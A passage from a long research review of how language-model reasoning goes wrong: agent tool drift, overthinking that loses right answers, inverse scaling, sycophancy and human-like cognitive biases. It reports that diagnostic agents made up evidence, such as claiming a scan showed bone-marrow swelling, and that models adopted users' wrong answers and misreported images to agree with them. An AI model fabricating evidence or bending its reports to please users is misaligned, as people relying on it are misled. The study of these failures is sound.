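The gaps in the first half are too small to distinguish from zero. Lee also found that after a call to a tool outside the canonical path, the next call was more likely to be outside it too, by 22.7 percentage points over a baseline of 18.1%. Lee concluded from these results that runs usually fail through gradual drift, in which each deviation makes another more likely, rather than through a single early mistake.

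The data also fit a simpler explanation, that a run calls unusual tools because it is already failing. In Lee's example, an agent had to create a project milestone on GitHub. The three canonical tools were for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task finished. The failed run matched the successful one for five steps, then switched to a different tool for fetching pages, made 32 more unusual calls and ended without writing the file. The unusual calls may have been attempts to get around an earlier problem. Adherence also falls when a run never reaches some of the canonical tools, so a run that breaks down for any reason will tend to score low. This would produce a gap mainly towards the end, which is where Lee found it.

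The small early gaps also don't rule out an early mistake, because adherence depends only on the names of the tools. An agent that opens the wrong file scores the same as one that opens the right file.

The 22.7-point rise could also have an ordinary cause. Some jobs require several calls to the same tool, and Lee reports that agents retried a failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. Both would put unusual calls next to each other without any drift. The rise was somewhat larger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7), as Lee's account predicts, but failed runs might also have more errors to retry. And if each call depended only on the one before it, the effect would shrink to about 5 points at the second call after a deviation (0.227²) and 1 point at the third, too quickly to carry an agent steadily further off course by itself.

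Lee's causal argument relies on the randomness in how the software picks tokens. This randomness explains why the same model can succeed on one run and fail on another, but it doesn't show that the choice of tools made the difference. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both low adherence and failure. Lee proposes an experiment that would settle much of this by copying a run at the three-quarter point, steering one copy back towards the canonical tools and leaving the other alone.

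The same doubt applies to Lee's proposed restart monitor, which would restart the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the three-quarter point. Lee estimates that success among these runs would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate comes from a statistical model, not a trial, and it assumes that the restarted runs would match the adherence of successful runs and that this would make them succeed more often. Restarting alone might produce about half of this gain, because the average run in the 515 combinations succeeded 49% of the time. The monitor would also need earlier successful runs of the same task and some way to tell when a run was three quarters complete.

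### Hypotheses that survive refutation

An agent that investigates a problem also has to give up an explanation when the evidence goes against it. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 138 medical cases and 150 computer failures at Lenovo. Agents built on GPT-5.1 saw only the initial symptoms or alerts and had to request tests, scans or logs before naming the cause. The researchers examined the failed cases of eight standard agent designs by hand. In 52.8% of these cases, the agent did not backtrack when evidence contradicted its hypothesis. In 22.2%, it made up evidence, and some cases involved both errors.

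In one example, an X-ray rules out an ankle fracture, but the model suggests a tiny fracture that X-rays cannot show, rather than soft-tissue damage. In another, a scan shows no sign of a suspected spinal infection, but the agent claims it shows swelling in the bone marrow.

An agent can be right to keep a hypothesis after a negative test, since tests can miss things, as X-rays miss some fractures. Suppose the probability of a fracture was 50% before the X-ray, and X-rays miss 10% of fractures but never show one that isn't there. After a clear X-ray, the probability of a fracture is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. With these numbers, an agent should keep the fracture on its list but investigate other explanations first.

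Luo and colleagues' own system stores hypotheses and evidence in a separate graph, and sends the agent back when a rival hypothesis overtakes the current one. A clinical researcher judged 39.9% of its diagnoses exactly right, compared with 26.1% for the best of the standard designs. In 30.9% of its failed cases, the system still didn't go back when it should have. Luo and colleagues attribute this largely to gaps in medical knowledge, which can prevent the agent from recognising that a result contradicts its hypothesis. This error differs from keeping a hypothesis after recognising that it has been refuted.

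One similar failure in people is belief perseverance, in which they keep a belief after learning that its basis was false. In experiments that Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard published in 1975, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their actual results, and later revealed that the scores were made up. Participants given good scores still rated their own ability higher than those given bad scores did. People may think of reasons for their success or failure, and they can still believe these reasons after learning that the scores were false. When the experimenters also explained this process, the participants' false impressions of themselves generally disappeared.

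Another is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, from 1960, is a classic demonstration. Participants were told that 2, 4 and 6 fitted a rule, and tried to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many suspected a rule like "even numbers that go up by two" and proposed sets that fitted it, such as 8, 10 and 12. The experimenter kept saying yes, because the actual rule was that the numbers had to increase. Only 6 of 29 participants found this rule without first announcing a wrong one.

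Testing examples that fit a guess can be sensible, because some of them would fail if the true rule were narrower than the guess. In Wason's task the true rule was broader, so only an example that didn't fit the participant's guess could expose the mistake.

Some of Wason's participants announced the same rule in different words after hearing that it was wrong. This is probably the closest match for the ankle example, in which the model also kept its idea and changed the details. Belief perseverance is a looser match, because Ross and colleagues withdrew the original evidence, while the X-ray supplied new evidence against the diagnosis.

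For a fairer comparison with Ross and colleagues' participants, experimenters could give a model a false test result, let it write an explanation, and then withdraw the result. If the model kept its diagnosis, they could delete the explanation from its context and ask again. A change in the answer would show that the written explanation had sustained the diagnosis, much as participants' own explanations may have sustained their beliefs in the 1975 study.

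## When more reasoning makes the answer worse

A model can also give up a correct answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, describe a model answering a counting question about a picture of bricks. It reached the correct count, six, but kept reasoning. It then wrote that two bricks were missing on the right-hand side and finally answered five. Its arithmetic was fine, but no bricks were missing there.

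Overthinking means reasoning past the point where the model could already have answered correctly. Often it only wastes time because the answer stays the same, but it is harmful when the model ends up with a wrong answer.

### Commitment, verdict and drift

To decide whether a model should stop, one has to compare the answer it would give now with the answer it would reach later. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define three quantities for this. The commitment π_t is the probability that the answer is correct if the model has to answer at step t. The verdict Φ_t is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it keeps reasoning. The drift b_t is the change in commitment to expect at the next step, given the chain so far:

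b_t = E[π_(t+1) − π_t]

At the end of the chain, commitment and verdict are equal, because the current answer is the final one. It follows that

π_t − Φ_t = −E[b_t + b_(t+1) + … ]

so stopping now improves accuracy exactly when the remaining drift is negative on average.

In this invented trace for the brick question, the model has two stretches of reasoning left. If it answered now, it would be right 90% of the time. In the next stretch, it has an 80% chance of recounting correctly and a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that bricks are missing. In the last stretch, it sometimes catches that mistake.

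| Point in the chain | Commitment | Verdict | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| After a correct recount | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| After "noticing" missing bricks | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 |

The expected commitment after the next stretch is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, down from 0.90 now, which gives the drift of −0.10. The verdict now is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85, so stopping now would gain 5 points. But once the model has made the mistake, it should continue, because its chance of being right is 45% if it continues and 20% if it stops.

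A forecast of whether a chain of reasoning will end correctly isn't enough to decide when to stop it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one chain and a 25% chance in the other, the first should stop and the second should continue. An accurate forecast also has no predictable trend, because it already includes the expected effect of further reasoning, so a steady forecast isn't evidence that the extra reasoning is harmless.

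### How often models lose a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. They counted a question as harmed if the model was right at some cut but wrong at the end. Across five vision-language reasoning models and six benchmarks, the share of harmed questions ranged from 3.9% on a test about diagrams to 23.3% on competition maths with figures. For two text-only models, Qwen3 and InternS1, the share was between 20% and 33% on hard science and maths questions.

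These rates include lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and guesses at random at each of ten cuts, with the last guess as its final answer. At least one of the first nine guesses will be right 92% of the time, and the last will be wrong 75% of the time. The method would therefore report a lost answer in 69% of cases, although the model never knew the answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harm was more common on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing correctly is easier. This is a fair point, but the two groups contained different questions, and a longer chain gives the model more chances to be right by accident.

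Zhou and colleagues tested more directly what happens when a model keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer. They gave problems from MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark, to a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and asked for its answer every 512 tokens. They found 379 points where it first had the right answer, then had it continue reasoning four separate times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

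The large gap between the two studies is probably due in part to how often the researchers asked for an answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked twice as often, the number of lost answers in 240 chains rose from five to seven. Difficulty seems to matter less, since their model lost answers in only 3.8% of chains on a much harder maths test. But their experiments covered only maths without images and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

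They also inserted a false correction into the model's reasoning at 90 points where the model was right. Each one stated that the model had made an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When it kept reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the false correction (94.4%). Stopping would have been a mistake here, as in the last row of the brick table.

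### Why accuracy curves can mislead

Researchers often plot accuracy against reasoning length and find that longer chains are less accurate. This can happen even if no answer gets worse. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running drops from 75% to 50%, although neither remaining answer has changed.

Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but finished chains, which were mostly right, dropped out of the average and lowered it by 24.4 points. The same explanation held in every setting where accuracy fell, across six models and two benchmarks. It may also explain why Caldarella and colleagues found that a chain had only about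 a 20% chance of still being right 100 steps after its first correct answer. Chains that long were unusual in their image tests and probably came from the hardest questions.

Stopping early can improve accuracy only slightly. Even using the right answers to stop each chain at its best point would have improved the two main models of Zhou and colleagues by only 1.8 and 2.5 points, though it would have saved 39% of the tokens. Rules that don't use the right answers did worse. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping once a model had given the same answer five times in a row. This roughly halved the reasoning length but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of lost answers rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, perhaps because some chains stopped before the model could correct its mistakes.

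### What goes wrong after the right answer

Caldarella and colleagues used another model, Qwen3.6-35B, to compare each harmed chain at the last point where it was right with its final version. Qwen classified the main cause of each of 4,842 failures as a visual, calculation or logical error. The table shows the percentages for two of the five models.

| Benchmark | Model | Visual | Calculation | Logical |
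| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVision | ThinkLite-VL | 73.8 | 4.8 | 21.4 |
| MathVision | R1-VL | 37.2 | 9.3 | 53.5 |
| MathVerse | ThinkLite-VL | 38.4 | 12.4 | 49.2 |
| MathVerse | R1-VL | 18.0 | 11.1 | 70.9 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | ThinkLite-VL | 64.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | R1-VL | 51.7 | 0.7 | 47.7 |

Calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any benchmark. In one logical error, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation. But the "logical" category covers any change of answer without new evidence, so it would also include a lucky guess that the model later replaced.

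### Training on the part that went wrong

Standard reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish between the part of a chain that found the answer and the part that lost it. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several solutions to a problem and each receives a reward r. The training signal for a solution is

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and it applies equally to every token. If one solution in four is right, with a reward of 1 against 0 for the others, each wrong one gets A = (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. A chain that found the right answer and then dropped it gets this penalty throughout, so training also discourages the reasoning that worked.

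Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, propose DASH, a method that divides each chain of reasoning wherever the model states an answer. Each stretch gets a positive signal if it leads to a correct answer and a negative signal if it leads to a wrong one. If the model first answers "six", which is correct, and later answers "five", the reasoning before "six" gets a weak positive signal and the reasoning after it gets a penalty that normally grows along the stretch. The method needs only the correct final answer, so no person or additional model has to judge the individual steps.

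DASH produced modest gains. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 56.95% to 57.48% when added to GRPO, and from 58.13% to 59.45% when added to a variant called DR-GRPO. Adding it to DR-GRPO lowered accuracy on one of the benchmarks, the AIME 2025 exam, by 2.8 points. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.1 points over GRPO. Small gains would be expected if models seldom lose right answers on such problems.

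### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Losses can be larger on tasks that contain tempting but irrelevant information. Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed several such tasks for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). Inverse scaling means that results get worse as a resource grows, in this case the amount of reasoning.

In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distraction was code snippets, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The reasoning often turned to the simple answer and then back to the irrelevant details.

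OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions but made another mistake. When a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, o3 tended to apply the puzzle's complicated solution. Adding distractions improved its accuracy, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. Similarly, GPT-5 gave the textbook answer to altered visual illusions.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model some students' actual grades largely corrected this. Longer reasoning made the model use more information but predict less accurately, which fits Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument that ignoring weak cues can improve predictions.

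Gema and colleagues compared short and long reasoning on the same questions, so finished chains dropping out of the average can't explain these results. In one comparison, they asked the model to think for longer, and the results are fairly good evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors. In the other, they let the model choose how long to think and ranked five answers to each question by the length of their reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit task with five distractions fell from 70% for the shortest to 30% for the longest, but a model may have written more in this comparison because it was already confused.

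The same problem affects their logic puzzles, where the models tested many hypotheses and repeatedly questioned earlier deductions in the longest chains. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a related finding that, on difficult benchmarks, wrong answers contained 418% more changes of approach than right ones. Changing approach might cause failures, but a model may also change approach because its current one is failing.

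The researchers built these tasks to bring out the effect, so the results can't show how common it is. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

### Longer chains and weaker attention to the picture

Long reasoning can also cause errors on questions about images, because the image tends to influence the answer less as the text grows. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models made more visual errors on five perception benchmarks. They also gave less attention to the image tokens and more to the instructions, and their attention to the image fell further as they reasoned for longer. In one example, a model correctly reported a gray wall after normal reasoning but got it wrong after longer reasoning.

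The researchers varied the length of the model's reasoning by calculating the average difference between its internal activations during long and short chains, then adding or subtracting a small multiple of that difference. Accuracy generally rose with length at first and then fell. It peaked at shorter lengths for questions about what was in the picture than for visual maths problems.

Some of the visual errors probably come from the models' training rather than from the length of their reasoning. When Liu and colleagues kept the format of a chain of thought but removed its content, the reasoning models did even worse on perception. Caldarella and colleagues found that their models were usually slightly more accurate on diagrams and general visual questions when they reasoned. Weaker attention to the image doesn't prove that a model has stopped using it. The tests covered only models with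 3 or 7 billion parameters from one family, and larger models were less affected.

### Giving way to the user

Models sometimes reason toward a wrong answer because the user believes it. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) studied where in the chain of reasoning this happens in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They took image questions that each of five models had answered correctly and asked them again with a message supporting a wrong answer. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer 57.9% of the time when the message simply stated it and 24.0% of the time when the message expressed great confidence in it.

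Three AI judges then identified the earliest stage at which a chain of reasoning went wrong: reading the image, drawing inferences, expressing doubt, acknowledging the user's belief, or stating the answer. On questions about clocks, 86 to 100% of the failures began when the model read the image. The models reported seeing a different time, closer to what the user had said. On questions about stereotypes, 64 to 100% began when the model acknowledged the user's belief. Failures on pathology images were split between these two stages.

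These locations are uncertain, and Islam and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory. Agreement on the stage was only fair to moderate, and the clock results rest on few images because no model had read more than 17 of the 62 clocks correctly. The researchers also found no consistent link between the length of a reasoning chain and whether the model gave in, so sycophancy isn't simply a result of reasoning for too long.

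One test of whether the reasoning affected the answer used questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. The test kept the user's message but replaced the model's reasoning with its own earlier, correct reasoning. This restored 79.2% of the right answers on maths problems with figures, but only 31.4% on the pathology questions.

The pathology questions were yes-or-no, and the models got only about 53 to 66% right before any pressure, so many of their right answers must have been guesses. A model that knows a quarter of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 62.5% right, and 60% of those right answers will be lucky guesses. Giving up a guess under pressure is different from abandoning something the model could see. It may be sensible for a model that has no idea to defer to the user, and some answers might have changed if the researchers had asked again without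 any pressure.

### Tasks on which deliberation harms people

People can also do worse when they think carefully, especially if they have to put their thoughts into words. In an experiment Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people who described a face from memory were worse at recognising it afterwards than people who had not described it. Words are too coarse to capture what distinguishes one face from another, and describing the face seems to interfere with the visual memory.

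In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chain of thought worsens models' performance on six tasks where deliberation worsens people's. It consistently did on three. The first was recognising faces. The second was judging whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar, which people often do better by relying on a feel for the examples than by looking for rules. On this task, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o did when answering directly. The third was learning labels for objects when some were exceptions to a simple rule, which took models longer with a chain of thought.

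On the other three tasks, the effects were mixed, which the researchers attribute to differences between people and models. For example, people choosing between apartments with many features can lose track of the features when they deliberate, because their working memory is limited, whereas a model has the whole list in its context. Another task involved imagining how far a glass must tilt before water pours out. People can do this by mentally simulating the movement. Verbal reasoning disrupts that simulation, but models may not have one to disrupt.

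Deliberation seems to cause similar errors in people and models when words or simple rules fit the task badly. It does not necessarily do so when the cause is a limit of the human mind. This comparison covers only the conditions under which deliberation helps or harms. The 36.3-point gap is between two different models, which may differ in more than whether they reason.

Newer tests show the same mixture of benefit and harm. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended reasoning helped models understand what people meant in social situations but hurt their performance on some questions about physics and the scope of words. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe, and found that long deliberation was associated with failure and that limiting it helped. Both papers' main results concern models,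 so they don't show whether deliberation would harm people on the same questions.

### How the losses compare with the gains

The losses should be weighed against the gains from reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues also made their models answer immediately. The first two columns of figures below show accuracy without and with reasoning, and the last shows the share of questions on which a model was right at some point but wrong at the end.

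| Model | Test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Right, then wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | GPQA (science) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 (maths) | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA (science) | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 (maths) | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| R1-VL | MathVerse (maths with figures) | 26.2% | 52.8% | 15.7% |
| R1-VL | AI2D (diagrams) | 79.6% | 80.3% | 7.8% |

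Reasoning raised accuracy by 19 to 33 points on the science and maths tests, after subtracting the correct answers it lost. A model trained to reason may be unusually bad at answering without it, which would exaggerate the gain. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems. But guessing inflates the last column too, so the table gives no reason to switch reasoning off for difficult maths or science.

On the diagrams, the gain was less than a point. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites other research that also found that a chain of thought helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks, and little or not at all on most others. When the benefit is that small, even a modest rate of lost answers can cancel it.

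Instead of reasoning through a problem, an agent can often look something up or run a program. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning interfered with this. One agent tried to do a calculation in its chain of thought and got it wrong, while the version without reasoning correctly used a code tool. Another was so sure of part of the answer that it searched for confirmation instead of the information it needed. A third concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it.

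## Human errors of probability and logic in model answers

Errors can build up over long chains of thought, but people also make systematic errors on questions that take only a minute. Psychologists have designed many such questions since the 1960s, and researchers now test language models on them. Newer models get most of the famous ones right, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. The questions appear with their answers in many textbooks and web pages, so a model may have learned the answers in training, a problem known as contamination.

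### Four human errors and how to test a model for them

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. A model shows the same bias if its estimates are higher after 65 than after 10, over enough separate runs to rule out chance. But a model that remembers today's true figure, 54 out of 193 countries or 28%, can give it without estimating. The people in the experiment were unsure of the answer, so a fair test needs a quantity that the model is also unsure of.

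In the Linda problem, people often judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A model that picks at random between the two options will commit the fallacy half the time, so it shows the human bias only if it chooses the feminist bank teller more often when the description suggests a feminist than when it doesn't. The test also needs a new character, because many texts that mention Linda also explain the fallacy, and a model may have learned the answer from them.

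Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is. In an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973, people read descriptions supposedly drawn at random from 100 files. Half the participants learned that the files described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half learned the reverse. Participants judged how likely it was that Jack, a careful man of 45 who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, was an engineer.

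Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in terms of odds:

odds of engineer, given the description = L × odds of engineer before reading it

L is how many times more often such a description fits an engineer than a lawyer. If L is 4, the odds that the person described is an engineer are 4 × 70/30 = 9.3 (a probability of 90%) with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and 4 × 30/70 = 1.7 (63%) with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The real value of L is unknown, but it is the same for both groups, so the first group's odds should be (70/30)/(30/70) = 5.4 times the second group's. Averaged over the descriptions, people's estimates were 55% and 50%, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2.

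A single estimate can't show base-rate neglect, because any answer could be right for some value of L. To show this neglect, the model has to give nearly the same answer for both mixtures. A model that has read about the experiment might make the opposite mistake and answer 70% and 30%, which ignores Jack's hobbies.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. If all students read, and some people who read are professors, it doesn't follow that some students are professors. Most people see this, but they are much less likely to see that the same form is invalid when the conclusion is believable, such as that some students write essays. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid syllogisms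 with believable conclusions about 90% of the time, according to Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though less often.

A model shows belief bias when it is more accurate on arguments where the conclusion's believability matches its logical validity than on arguments where the two conflict. Contamination is easier to avoid in tests of this bias because experimenters can fill the same logical form with new words.

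### Belief questions and preference questions

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from four families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama) on 16 questions from studies of people. The twelve comprised a large model, a smaller model of the same generation and an older model from each family, all released between 2022 and 2024. Ten questions concerned beliefs and had a right answer under logic or probability theory. The other six concerned preferences, such as choices between gambles. Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (the error most people make) or other.

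One of the belief questions was Peter Wason's selection task, a logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the E and the 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break it, but many people choose the E and the 4. The table shows how often the large models gave the rational answer to this and three other belief questions.

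| Model | Anchoring | Linda problem | Engineers and lawyers | Selection task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

Most of Claude's answers about the engineers were neither rational nor human-like. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Gemini gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, Claude to four, and GPT-4 and Llama to three.

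The newer large models were about 41 percentage points more likely than the older models to give a rational answer about beliefs, but 23 points less likely to give one about preferences. Compared with small models of the same generation, large models were 24 points more likely to answer rationally about beliefs and 33 points less likely to do so about preferences.

The belief tests were easier than the human ones in one respect. Tversky and Kahneman showed each person only one number on the wheel, while Bini and colleagues put both numbers into a single prompt, with an instruction to treat the two scenarios as separate. Seeing both scenarios could help a model give matching estimates, and could likewise help it account for the change in the proportion of engineers. Perfect scores on the Linda problem, which the researchers asked in nearly its original words, could also result from contamination.

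It is unclear which standard to use for the preference results. In one question, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A bettor picks an urn and wins $20 for drawing red, then picks again for a prize for drawing black. All four large models always chose the known urn both times, as most people do. Let q be the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Strictly preferring the known urn for red implies that q is below 1/2, but strictly preferring it for black implies that q is above 1/2, so no value of q is consistent with both choices.

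But the models had to pick an urn. A bettor who thinks that q is exactly 1/2 finds the urns equally good, so they can choose the known one both times without contradiction. Some decision theorists also think it reasonable to avoid unknown odds. With only six preference questions, a few debatable questions can change the result substantially, so the finding that advanced models have less rational preferences is much less secure than the finding about beliefs.

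### Problems the models had not seen

One experiment by Bini and colleagues used freshly generated numbers, which no model could have memorised. The models saw a graph of 40 values, each calculated from the one before it:

next value = ρ × current value + random noise

If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People forecast as if ρ were larger than it is, so they expect high values to stay high. The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) made the same error. The large models forecast the next value almost correctly but made the error when forecasting five steps ahead, where people's forecasts are also worse. Giving the large models the formula made their short-term forecasts more biased, but it made people in the original study no better or worse at forecasting.

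Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested contamination more directly. They ran eight recent models, each with and without a chain of thought, on 50 standard probability exercises from a university textbook and 20 problems on which intuition tends to mislead people. Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems, where ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest at 84%.

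The researchers then compared famous paradoxes with disguised versions that kept the same mathematical structure. The models were nearly perfect on most of the originals, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognised the original paradoxes anyway, so the true benefit of familiarity may be larger. But a disguise can also make a problem harder to understand, which may explain part of the drop.

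A reversed version of the Monty Hall problem gives clearer evidence. In the classic problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without the car, and the contestant wins two times in three by switching to the remaining door. In the version by Avena and colleagues, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep instead. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other two doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

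| Behind the chosen door | Probability beforehand | Chance that the host reveals the ordinary sheep | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valuable sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The chance that the contestant already has the valuable sheep is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3, so it is better to stay. Several models answered "switch", which is hard to explain as a slip in calculation because it is the solution to the famous problem. GPT-5 similarly gave textbook answers to altered illusions. A person who knew the classic puzzle might well make the same mistake, though, so this error doesn't set models apart from people.

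### Misleading hints and biased users

An agent usually gets its questions from someone who already holds an opinion. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to their problems, presented as the user's own view. Accuracy fell by an average of 11% of its original level when the message contained only a number, chosen to match a typical human error, and by 7% when it also contained a faulty argument for that number. Accuracy fell by 34% when the wrong answer and its justification came from another model that had failed on the same problem. With a drop of that size, a model that scored 59% without a hint would score about 39%.

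The models were more easily misled by a model's mistake than by an imitation of a human mistake. This may be because the model-written hint came from the best model that got the problem wrong, so its argument was probably more convincing than one written to contain a fallacy. Using a chain of thought did not clearly protect the models. These results matter for systems in which one agent checks another's work.

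A user can also reason in a biased way without proposing an answer. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether this makes a model more biased. They used decision problems in two versions, one of which contained something that should not affect the answer. For example, one anchoring item in the benchmark they drew on begins with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget. The bias score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is based on how much the answers to the two versions differ. The researchers averaged its absolute value.

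They measured this score with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message and after a biased one. This separates two effects:

total effect = effect of any message + effect of its biased content

| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
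| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the total effect of a biased message on the score was 0.051. Having any message at all raised the score by 0.086, and the biased content lowered it by 0.035. A neutral message raised the score in all eight models tested except Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in most of the models biased content then lowered it somewhat. Users who showed a particular bias, such as anchoring, were no more likely to induce that bias in the model than users with a different bias.

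These results suggest that tests with a single isolated question can misjudge how biased a model is in conversation. But because the average ignores the sign of each score, it will rise if a model's answers scatter more widely in both directions after a message, even without systematic bias. The conversation also included the model's own reply to the user's first message, which could have influenced its later decision. Most of the models date from 2024.

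### Believable conclusions and valid arguments

The closest match between models and people so far comes from logic. Lampinen and colleagues studied content effects, in which the subject matter of an argument influences judgements that should depend only on its form. They wrote new problems to avoid contamination and gave them to both people and models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. There were three tasks:

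- **Simple inferences.** Given that puddles are bigger than seas, the participant had to say whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. People and models were both highly accurate, and content had no clear effect on the accuracy of either.
- **Syllogisms.** People and all the models did better when believability agreed with logic. For the most part, both tended to accept an argument with a believable conclusion whether or not it was valid.
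- **The selection task.** Content helped again when the rule was realistic. People typically find it easier to check a rule such as "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21" than a rule about letters and numbers. The people in this experiment did no better than chance overall, though those who took longer were more accurate. The models generally did better than people and were more affected by content.

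Beyond the similarity in average scores, individual syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even among syllogisms of the same type. The same conditions therefore strengthened or weakened the error in both people and models.

Many reasoning models have since lost most of this bias, but some still show it. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (December 2025) compares 14 models. It measures belief bias as a model's accuracy on syllogisms where logic agrees with intuition minus its accuracy on those where it doesn't.

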